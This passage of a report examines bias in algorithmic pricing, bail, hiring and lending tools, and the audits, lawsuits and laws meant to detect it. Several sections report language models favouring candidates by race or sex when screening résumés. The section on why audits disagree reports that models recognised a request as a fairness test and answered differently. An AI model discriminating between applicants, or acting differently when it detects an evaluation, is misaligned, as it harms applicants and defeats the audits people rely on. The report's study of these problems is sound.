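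The reasons for the adoption gap are unknown. In an online forum, hosts who liked the tool said it saved time, while others distrusted it or thought its prices were too low. Black hosts in the most educated neighbourhoods were the least likely to use it. The estimated extra gain for Black adopters in the most educated quarter of neighbourhoods was about $14 a day, similar to the $15 in the next quarter, but so uncertain that it could easily have been zero. Mehta, in *Can AI address racial disparity in pricing?*, suggests promoting the tool to the other Black hosts because only they stand to gain money from it, but these estimates don't clearly support that claim.

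An Airbnb spokesperson told Tech Brew (2021) that the number of active American listings using the tool had grown by more than 50% in three years, and that the company planned to examine its use by perceived race. Growth in total use doesn't show whether the adoption gap closed.

### Why the same price cut had different effects

Before the tool, Black hosts charged similar prices to white hosts with equivalent properties but received 20% fewer bookings, possibly because some guests were prejudiced. The tool cut both groups' prices by similar amounts, but Black hosts gained more because their bookings rose more.

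Suppose that at a price of p dollars, a white host gets 100 − 0.5p bookings per 100 nights and a Black host with the same kind of property gets 100 − 0.6p. At $100, the white host gets 50 bookings and the Black host gets 40. The white host's revenue is highest at $100 and the Black host's at about $83. If nine in ten listings belong to white hosts, a tool that ignores race and fits the average demand will set a price of about $98 for both. If both hosts had been charging $110, this cut would raise the white host's revenue by $48 per 100 nights and the Black host's by $297. But the white host would still earn about $2 less per 100 nights than at their own best price, and the Black host about $130 less.

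Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that including race, or features that correlate with it, could narrow the gap further. Mehta notes that American law forbids the explicit use of race in such algorithms. Even if the law allowed it, setting lower prices for Black hosts would raise their income by rewarding guests' prejudice with a discount. Mehta also suggests hiding hosts' photos until guests have booked, but warns that prejudiced guests might then judge hosts by their names or avoid neighbourhoods with many Black residents.

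### Overrides by judges

Some of the best measurements of how people respond to recommendations come from American courts, where many judges decide similar cases and keep records. According to the Minneapolis Fed, Kentucky's bail algorithm gave each defendant points for risk factors. From 2011 to 2013, scores of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared cases in which judges received explicit recommendations with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright argues that this is because the recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant later commits a crime. Recruiters may have a similar incentive, because a bad hire is easier to defend if the software recommended the person.

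A 2019 study described in The Intercept (2020) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. The moderate band is wide, so a fair comparison has to match defendants on their scores, not only on the label. The Intercept also quotes the law professor Megan Stevenson, whose study of Kentucky found that judges gradually returned to their old habits. By early 2016, more than half of the initial effect had disappeared. A company that evaluates a tool a month after launch could therefore get quite a different result from one that waits three years.

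Judges may have good reasons to override an algorithm, but their overrides have a poor record. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. A rule against all overrides would still lose whatever the other 10% know.

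The court decisions were real and had serious consequences, so they are good evidence that people can override predictions often and unevenly. The effects are unlikely to be the same size in a company, because judges are independent and face public anger mainly over people they release, while an employer can require recruiters to explain every override.

### People who follow a biased recommendation

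Employers increasingly use language models to screen applicants, and audits have found that these models can favour some racial groups. In tests cited by *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), models preferred résumés with white-associated names 85% of the time. A recruiter who checks the recommendations might catch this bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this possibility in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) with 528 people recruited online in the United States.

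Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which let the researchers exclude participants who weren't paying attention. All the candidates were men. Participants did the task once without help and three times with simulated recommendations. Some recommendations were neutral, some were as biased as three real language models had been in a separate test, and some favoured one race completely.

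Participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally when they saw no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations for a high-status job, such as nurse practitioner, completely favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in 90% of choices for white candidates and 91% for non-white candidates.

Participants had to pick three of the four qualified candidates, so favouring a group meant choosing both of its members and one from the other group. The 90% figure is how often participants favoured white candidates in this way, not the share of chosen candidates who were white. It means each white candidate had a 95% chance of an interview and each non-white candidate had a 55% chance, for an impact ratio of 0.58. When the recommendations were as biased as those of the real models, participants favoured white candidates for high-status jobs 75% of the time, which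 corresponds to chances of 87.5% and 62.5% and a ratio of 0.71.

Doubting the recommendations did not fully protect participants from their influence. When the recommendations completely favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs, even people who said the recommendations were poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than people who saw no recommendations. Taking a test of unconscious associations about race and status before choosing seemed to shift some choices about 13% away from the stereotype. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak support for bias training.

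The design probably exaggerates how closely recruiters would follow such advice. The candidates were equally qualified and participants couldn't choose equal numbers from each group, so they needed a tiebreaker and could use the recommendation as one. They also received a flat payment of $8.65 and would never work with anyone they chose. A recruiter has more reason to disagree with the advice when one applicant is plainly better. But many real shortlists contain close calls, and recruiters are often in a hurry.

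### Do human overseers correct discrimination?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of certain AI systems, partly to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether such oversight works. In the experiment, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants for jobs or loans (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

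The applicants were real people who had taken part earlier. "Job applicants" had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. "Borrowers" had received money and decided how much to return. The researchers trained two kinds of model to predict these results. The generic model used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The fair model used neither. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with one of the models or with no help, and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those who had a model whether it could lead them to discriminate.

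This warning did not change how closely participants followed the model, and they did not follow it very closely with or without the warning. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model.

Without a model, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, their preference for women disappeared, but their bias over nationality did not shrink. With the generic model, they discriminated against women, and applicants from Italy also did worse. Professionals also tended to choose the kind of applicant they had earlier said they preferred, and using a model neither removed nor strengthened this tendency.

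The two experiments disagree sharply about how much people rely on recommendations. As a rough comparison, imagine someone who follows the recommendation in a share f of cases and otherwise tosses a coin. They will make the recommended choice with probability

f + (1 − f)/2

so the 90% in Wilson and colleagues' experiment implies that f is about 0.8, while the 55% here implies about 0.1. The professionals had money at stake, and their applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, which gave them other grounds for choosing. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for a particular company.

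In both experiments, a biased model pushed decisions in the direction of its bias, which is the finding that matters most for oversight. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the model, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. An employer can address these problems more easily than it can remove prejudice.

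### Work that seems fairer

People may also respond differently to a decision because they believe an algorithm made it. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bing Bai, Hengchen Dai and colleagues tested this at a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. For 15 days, half the workers received their lists of goods to collect from a person, and the other half from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm. In fact, the same rule assigned the lists in both groups.

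Workers who received lists from the machine rated the process about one standard deviation fairer, a large difference, and collected goods 15.6–17.9% more efficiently. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* adds that the experiment covered nearly 4,500 lists but only 50 workers, and that the workers who cared most about fairness improved the most. A second experiment with different workers gave similar results.

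Workers can see assignments as fair even when they are unequal between groups. Both groups in the experiment got their lists by the same rule, so the machine could not have distributed the work more equally. Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* explains that the effect came from workers' trust in the procedure, not from fairer assignments. If the rule had given older workers heavier goods, the machine could have made that rule look fairer too. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) suggests that workers might even accept worse terms. A staff survey therefore can't replace a comparison of who gets which work.

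It is also unclear whether the machine made workers faster or the person made them slower. Before the experiment, workers took a printed list from a pile, so nobody could favour some workers over others.

The gain in productivity may not carry over to work where a manager's knowledge is useful. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases chosen either by their managers or by an algorithm. The algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by five percentage points. Unlike the warehouse experiment, this one changed the assignments, so it measured what the agency lost when managers stopped choosing them. Suggested completion dates, which the researchers assigned separately, raised on-time completion by about four percentage points.

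### Can an algorithm be less biased than the people it replaces?

A biased model may still be an improvement if the people it replaces are worse, and there is plenty of evidence that people discriminate. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite field experiments in which 1,801 Airbnb hosts were 19.2 percentage points less likely to accept a request from a guest with an African-American-sounding name. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) found that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City came from the disparate impact of judges' decisions rather than differences in the risk of misconduct.

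Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in 2018 that algorithms can also make discrimination easier to prove. A recruiter who turns down a woman may give a false reason, or may not know the real one. An investigator can look up what a model was trained to predict and on which data, then alter one detail of an application and see whether the score changes. Isley and colleagues did this with male and female versions of real applications. The same test would not work on an admissions officer, who could not read every application twice and forget the first reading. Kleinberg and his co-authors added that these advantages depend on rules requiring organisations to keep the necessary records and open them to inspection.

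Some evidence from real hiring counts against the assumption that automation must make hiring less equal. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a field study by Pisanelli (2022) in which a simple language model screened résumés. The gap between men and women in interview invitations was almost two-thirds smaller than when recruiters did the screening. Li and colleagues' exploring model, which the company never used, would have interviewed more Black and Hispanic applicants than the company's recruiters did. However, a smaller gap between groups does not always mean that hiring is fairer.

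How much of such an improvement reaches applicants depends on the people who use the model. Suppose recruiters on their own invite men at a rate 12 percentage points higher than women, and the model's recommendations have a gap of only 4 points. If recruiters follow the model in a share f of cases, chosen without regard to sex, and otherwise decide as before, the final gap is

4f + 12(1 − f)

The gap falls to 5.6 points at f = 0.8 but is still 11.2 at f = 0.1. If the model were more biased than the recruiters, those who ignored it would be protecting applicants. An employer therefore can't decide whether to encourage overrides until it has measured the model's gap and the recruiters' gap separately.

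A shared model can also do harm that separate recruiters would not, even if it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a qualified woman applies to ten employers, and each has a recruiter who wrongly rejects half of all qualified women. If the recruiters' mistakes are independent, her chance of being rejected by all ten is about one in 1,000. If all ten employers instead use the same model, which wrongly rejects 30% of qualified women, and she sends each the same application, her chance is 30%. Real recruiters share many prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent and the true difference is smaller. A study of one employer cannot detect this harm, because it appears only when every employer rejects the same person.

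## What outside audits can and cannot find

An evaluation can miss bias if its test data don't represent everyone the company will use the system on, or if its performance measures don't suit the way people will use the system. Suresh and Guttag call this evaluation bias.

Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of group A and 25% of group B. Group B makes up 20% of applicants but only 5% of the test records. The overall error rate will be 6% in the test but 9% among real applicants. Reporting the groups separately would help, but with 1,000 test records, only 50 come from group B, so the measured error rate for that group could easily be anywhere from 13% to 37%.

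Better test data won't reveal bias that comes from a wrong target. The health-care algorithm would have passed a check against its own target, since its scores were roughly calibrated for spending. A test of the model alone also misses any gap that recruiters create by overriding its recommendations.

### Averages that hide individual jobs

Suppose a vendor's tool screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, and 100 people from each group apply for each.

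| Job | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50 | 80 | 0.63 |
| Finance | 60 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 110 | 110 | 1.00 |

Each job has a large disparity, but the combined figures show none. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) quotes Sarah Bana as saying that she and her colleagues found roughly this pattern in real hiring.

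*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from the vendor pymetrics, which has job applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, the vendor trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from people chosen at random from its own database. The records cover about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

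Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had an impact ratio below 0.8 and a gap too large to attribute to chance, even after accounting for the number of positions tested. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most favoured group in those positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

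About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the true figures could differ. The vendor had tried to remove such disparities while building each model. An employer therefore can't rely on a test made before launch and needs to repeat it on actual applicants.

The same records include people who applied to several employers, and 4% of those who applied for ten positions got no recommendation at all. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average rate, only about 0.02% of people would have been rejected ten times. This comparison is rough because some positions were much more selective than others, but the observed rate was also higher than a baseline that uses each position's own rejection rate. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and the rejections were consistent with companies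 deciding independently.

A shared vendor therefore seems to make repeated rejection more common, as expected if its models make similar judgements. The records don't measure who would have done the jobs well, so they can't show how many rejections were mistakes. They also don't explain the racial disparities. According to Stanford (2026), the researchers don't yet know why the tools are biased.

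### Four causes of the same impact ratio

Suppose a hiring system selects 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.6. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a gap this large would appear only about four times in 1,000 if the system selected both groups at the same rate.

Suppose also that 50 applicants in each group would do the job well, and that the system selects only from these applicants. It has then selected all the good applicants in group A and missed 20 in group B. At least four different faults could produce this result.

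| Cause | Why the system misses 20 people | Repair | Data that would reveal the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor target | Managers underrate two in five of group B's good workers, and the model learns to predict managers' ratings | Predict something closer to real performance | A measure of performance that doesn't depend on managers' opinions |
| Missing records | The 20 went to colleges from which the employer has never hired, and the model gives unfamiliar colleges low scores | Collect outcomes for people from those colleges | A count of past hires by college, and results for some applicants with low scores |
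| Pooled model | The 20 took a career break, which goes with weaker performance in group A but not in group B, and group A supplies most of the records | Record the reason for the break, or fit the groups separately where the law allows | Predictions and outcomes for existing staff, compared by group and career break |
| Overrides | The model recommends 50 people from each group, and recruiters reject 20 of those from group B | Change how recruiters make and justify overrides | A log of every recommendation and final decision |

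The log is the easiest place to start. If the model itself recommended 50 people from group A and 30 from group B, and recruiters followed it, overrides are not the cause. The employer can then compare its existing staff's scores with their later performance. If the pooled model is at fault, people in group B who took career breaks will have done better than it predicted. If records are missing, there will be nobody from the unfamiliar colleges to check. If the managers' ratings are a poor target, the predictions will still agree with them and the comparison will show no problem, so the employer needs evidence from outside those ratings.

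Several causes can also act together. Suppose the model recommends 50 people from group A and 40 from group B, and recruiters then reject ten of the 40. The ratio is 0.8 for the model's step and 0.75 for the recruiters', which multiply to 0.6 overall. Stopping the overrides would raise the overall ratio to 0.8, just enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule, but the model would still fail to recommend ten good applicants.

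The example assumes that the groups contain equal numbers of good applicants. If only 30 people in group B could do the job, the system would have made no mistakes, and the ratio would still be 0.6. An outsider who knows only how many people applied and how many the system selected can't tell these situations apart.

### Testing with matched résumés

An outsider can test directly whether a system reacts to signs of race or sex. In a paired-résumé audit, researchers submit two applications that are identical except for a name or another sign of identity, and compare the responses. Economists developed the method to study employers. It is much easier to use on language models, because a researcher can put the same question to a model thousands of times without taking up recruiters' time.

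Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied it to 14 language models. Each model read 24,024 pairs of profiles, matched to real American job postings, and answered yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. Only the pairs with different answers affect the gap:

gap = (pairs where only the white-sounding name got a yes − pairs where only the Black-sounding name did) ÷ all pairs

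GPT-3.5, released in 2023, gave the same answer for both names in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. In the 1,396 pairs with different answers, white-sounding names won 953 and the other group won 443. If names made no difference, each group should have won about 698, give or take about 40. Across all pairs, the gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of white-sounding names.

Three other audits used different material and asked different questions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) added details about real companies to the prompt. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) compared ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate salaries, recommend jobs and describe the candidate.

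| Audit | Models | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models | Résumés with and without company details | Little bias in simple tests; with realistic details, gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 models released from 2023 to 2026 | 24,024 pairs per model for race, 48,048 for sex | GPT-3.5 favoured white and male candidates by about 2 points; later models showed no clear gap, or favoured Black candidates by up to 3.0 points and women by up to 5.8 |
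| Vohra and Ravikiran | Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 | 40,726 requests on hiring, lending and medical triage | None of 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests |
| Keita and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral | 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions | Salary estimates 1.0–2.8% higher for male versions; less consistent differences by race |

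### Why the audits disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from the models' ages. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the old bias and then reduced it, since GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap by race or sex. But GPT-3.5 was the only 2023 model they tested, so the claim that models of that generation favoured white men depends on it alone.

Bias can depend as much on the prompt as on the model. Karvonen and Marks told every model not to discriminate, which was enough to prevent gaps between groups in simple tests. Gaps appeared when the prompt also named the company, described its culture or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models' decisions also changed when a résumé mentioned a historically Black college instead of a mostly white one. The models' explanations for their decisions sounded neutral. An employer therefore can't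 rule out bias by removing names or by reading the model's explanations.

An audit's result also depends on the outcome it measures. In Keita and colleagues' study, every model gave higher salary estimates for the male versions of résumés, while Gao and colleagues found that most later models favored women for interviews. Both results could be true of the same model. Because the male and female versions in the salary study also differed in wording, with phrases such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women, Keita and colleagues repeated the test on 300 résumés, changing only the name, title and pronouns. The male version still got a higher estimate from three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but from only one of four prompted to act as a senior expert. Where these changes had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths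 of the original gap.

Another audit, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), reports that six open models gave women lower scores when the job advertisement stressed assertive qualities, and gave non-white candidates lower scores when it contained coded signs of exclusion. Most of the recent results in the table go in the opposite direction. One likely reason for the difference is that the models saw an explicit label for the candidate's group. A further test identified this label as the main cause, but real résumés seldom have one.

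Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the form of the question explains such conflicts. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal in hiring, lending or triage. For hiring, their evidence was precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the earlier study, but for lending and triage it was not. Being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a place, an effect at least comparable to that of any demographic difference. This could matter if an employer lists applicants alphabetically, since surnames are related to ethnicity.

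Models can also detect a test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models one application under four names, and the models ranked all four candidates equal every time. When later asked what the request was for, the models usually identified it as a test of fairness or bias. The result was the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show a hidden racial preference. They also don't show how a model would rank real applicants, who are never identical. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on disguised tests, in which the applications varied in quality and each race appeared equally often at every level.

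The researchers nearly drew a false conclusion. Rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. They then noticed that the Black names in that part of the experiment were on weaker applications. When they compared ratings for the same applications, the difference almost disappeared.

An employer should therefore test the exact model, prompt and format it uses, and test again when any of them changes. Even a perfect paired audit covers only reactions to the details researchers change. The pymetrics models never received names or résumés, so swapping names would have revealed nothing about their disparities. In the example with a ratio of 0.6, the model that penalises career breaks would treat two résumés that differed only in name the same way.

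### What New York City's audit law has yielded

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year. They must publish a summary, including impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and tell applicants that they use the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if its audit shows a large disparity.

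In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that outweigh or largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that its tool does not, so the published ratios are unlikely to be typical.

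Even full compliance might not reveal the pattern in the pymetrics records. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's own example calculation seems to merge data from different positions and employers. A vendor with the pymetrics figures could then report a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants without disclosing the positions where the ratio fell below 0.8.

The law allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but the city has done little to find violations. In December 2025, the State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, which is a weak way to enforce this law because applicants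 have little reason to suspect that an employer used a tool it did not disclose.

### What *Mobley v. Workday* has disclosed

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over information that no audit law requires it to publish. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring tools and been rejected every time. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the judge allowed a disparate impact claim but rejected the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate.

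The case is nearly four years old but still at an early stage. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss further claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). In September the plaintiffs asked to represent whole classes of applicants. In November Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age-discrimination claim. The hearing on both requests is on 9 March 2027, and the court has not decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

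The court papers show why an outsider would struggle to audit these tools. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings, which describe three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application meets the employer's requirements, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says that two companies built them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. An applicant who is rejected through Workday's website can't tell whether any of these features affected the decision.

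Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features have no effect. The plaintiffs cite testimony from a Workday witness that employers received more than 356 million applications through its system in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Most applications would end in rejection with or without the features, and people who join such a lawsuit are especially likely to have been rejected.

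The list of employers that enabled a feature could support a much better test. An analyst could compare impact ratios at each employer before and after it switched the feature on, using changes over the same period at employers that never did as a baseline. This would require data on applicants' demographic groups. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the data it handed over in discovery do not include age, and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse them and gave no opinion on causation.

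### Whether the law will produce better evidence

American federal agencies are unlikely to supply much of this evidence soon. A 2025 executive order told them to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and the employment commission plans to withdraw parts of its guidelines. Private lawsuits can continue, but a plaintiff usually has to find signs of a disparity before a court will order a company to open its records, which is hard for a rejected applicant who sees only their own result.

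The European Union's AI Act treats hiring systems as high-risk and would require providers and employers to keep records of how they work. These include automatic logs, which could help show whether a disparity came from the model or from the staff who used it. When Bommasani and colleagues wrote in May 2026, these duties were due to apply from 2 August, but the European Commission had already proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest. Employers may therefore not yet be keeping such records.

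### Can a useless tool pass a bias audit?

A tool that chose applicants by lottery would select about the same share of every group and favour neither name in a paired-résumé audit, so it would pass both tests without measuring anything about the applicants. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) thinks some real products may be little better than a lottery. He knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of validity, meaning whether its scores predict how well people do the job. Journalists who tested one video-interview tool found that the same recording got a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

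Narayanan argues that vendors have used bias audits for publicity while avoiding the question of whether their tools work. He also thinks a useless tool harms applicants even if it treats all groups alike, because they have to perform for a machine and guess what will score well. Employers use such tools mostly to hire for lower-paid work, such as retail and call centres. An audit that compares groups within one company's applicants will not detect that pattern.

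The main reply is that audits make disparities visible and give people a way to act on them. Narayanan accepts part of this, and credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for the cases in which companies and police forces changed their systems. One of his examples, Amazon's résumé tool, is doubtful because Amazon had abandoned it before Reuters reported on it. But the pymetrics study shows that an outside comparison can find disparities that a vendor's own published figures did not show.

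A measured disparity can also lead to the evidence that Narayanan wants, because an employer that has to defend a tool with unequal effects as job-related must produce evidence of its validity. Without a disparity, the employer has no such obligation, so his objection still applies to a tool that is equally useless for everyone.

Researchers have begun to test validity from outside. For *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote résumés that met a job's requirements, then made stronger versions by adding qualifications the employer preferred and weaker versions by removing required ones. A valid screener should always choose the stronger résumé. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 96% of pairs, but many of the nine models tested were less reliable. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models often chose one instead of declining to choose,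 and for some jobs, such as software engineering, some favoured Black and female candidates.

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that a model can be better at recognising qualifications and still change its decision when only a résumé's presentation changes. Simple keyword matching was more consistent, with 4–5% of decisions changing, but that doesn't mean it assesses applicants more accurately.

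These tests measure whether a model gives higher scores to applicants with better qualifications on paper. They can't show whether high-scoring applicants would do better work than low-scoring ones, because employers see job performance only for the people they hire, a problem known as selective labels. Only the employer can find out, by hiring some applicants with low scores.

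## Repairs that were tried, and the case for examining the whole system

If an organisation changes only one stage of a system and a disparity shrinks, that stage was probably contributing to it. The repair of the health-care algorithm was good evidence because only the target changed. Many repairs are weaker evidence. A lender, for example, can close any gap in approval rates by giving one group a lower cutoff, whether the gap came from the data, the target or the loan officers, so the lender learns nothing about the cause by closing it this way.

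### A search for a fairer lending model

Upstart, an American lending platform, uses a model to approve and price personal loans, based partly on applicants' education. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this. That December, the company, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor to test the model. Relman Colfax's *Fourth and Final Report of the Independent Monitor* (2024) describes these events.

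Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admissions-test scores to grouping them by graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes for what it called minority-serving institutions. If graduates of one of these colleges earned 10% more than the average for such colleges, the model would treat the college as 10% above the average for all colleges. These changes may have helped, but the monitor had not yet measured anything, so its reports can't show by how much.

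Relman Colfax's *Third Report of the Independent Monitor* (2022) follows the three steps of disparate-impact law, the first of which is to look for a disparity. The monitor used an impact ratio of 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule, and found that the ratio for Black applicants fell below it in 2021 and again in early 2022. The public reports omit the exact ratio. The monitor did not adjust for creditworthiness, so the gap alone did not show that Upstart had broken the law.

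The second step is to determine whether the model serves a legitimate business need, and the monitor assumed that it did. The third is to search for an alternative that would meet the same need with a smaller disparity. The monitor retrained the model with many combinations of its existing features and training settings and compared the results. According to Black and colleagues, the monitor ruled out techniques that would have used race to alter the model because they might have been illegal.

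Most candidate models lost too much accuracy or did not improve the approval ratios. The monitor focused on two, which it called Model 2 and Model 4.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Impact ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants | Better | Better still, with every group at 0.90 or above |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
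| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart keeps the details of its error measure secret, so an outsider can't tell how much error one point represents. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts every loan correctly, which favours that model. If that model wrongly predicts that someone will default, the estimate counts a loan to that person as a loss for any alternative model that approves it. The monitor's tests suggested that all three models predicted too many defaults.

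Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished. The firm could only recommend applying the same method to later versions. No one used Model 2 to make loans, so its benefits are estimates from past applications.

The search shows that part of the disparity depended on the choice of features and settings, because the target and the borrowers' records stayed the same, but it does not show which features mattered or why. Black and colleagues argue that a blind search at one point in the pipeline is almost certainly expensive and inefficient, and that looking for causes at every stage might have produced a good alternative sooner. No one tested this on Upstart's model. The search did have an important limitation, because the training data contained only loans that Upstart had approved. If an earlier model had wrongly refused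 some type of applicant, every candidate model could repeat the mistake.

### How much accuracy can a fairer model lose?

The monitor and Upstart never agreed on when an alternative model is accurate enough. Relman Colfax calculated that the average error of Upstart's model had a standard error of 10 points, meaning it would typically vary by about that much from one set of test records to another. It proposed accepting any alternative whose average error was within 10 points of the existing model's. Upstart wanted to test both models on the same records and compare them directly.

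Suppose the existing model's errors on five sets of records are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 points, and an alternative model's are 85, 95, 105, 115 and 125. The existing model's average error is 100, with a standard error of about 7, so the alternative's average of 105 passes the monitor's test. But the alternative has a larger error on all five sets, so it would fail Upstart's test.

Upstart's comparison is the better test of whether one model is less accurate than another. It doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to matter to a lender, which was the monitor's concern. But the monitor's range is a poor measure of that too, because it depends on the amount of test data. When Relman Colfax recalculated the range from 15 sets of records instead of five, it shrank from 10 points to about 5. Model 2, at 4.8 points, would only just have passed, though its predictions hadn't changed.

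The monitor addressed the question more directly by testing two simplified models on later loans. It trained both on loans made before December 2018, and chose one of them to reduce the disparity. The fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher than the other model's on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. The other model's advantage nearly disappeared within months, so it is a weak reason to accept a larger disparity. However, the monitor had used data up to early 2021 to decide which features to drop, so the 2019 loans were not a fully independent test.

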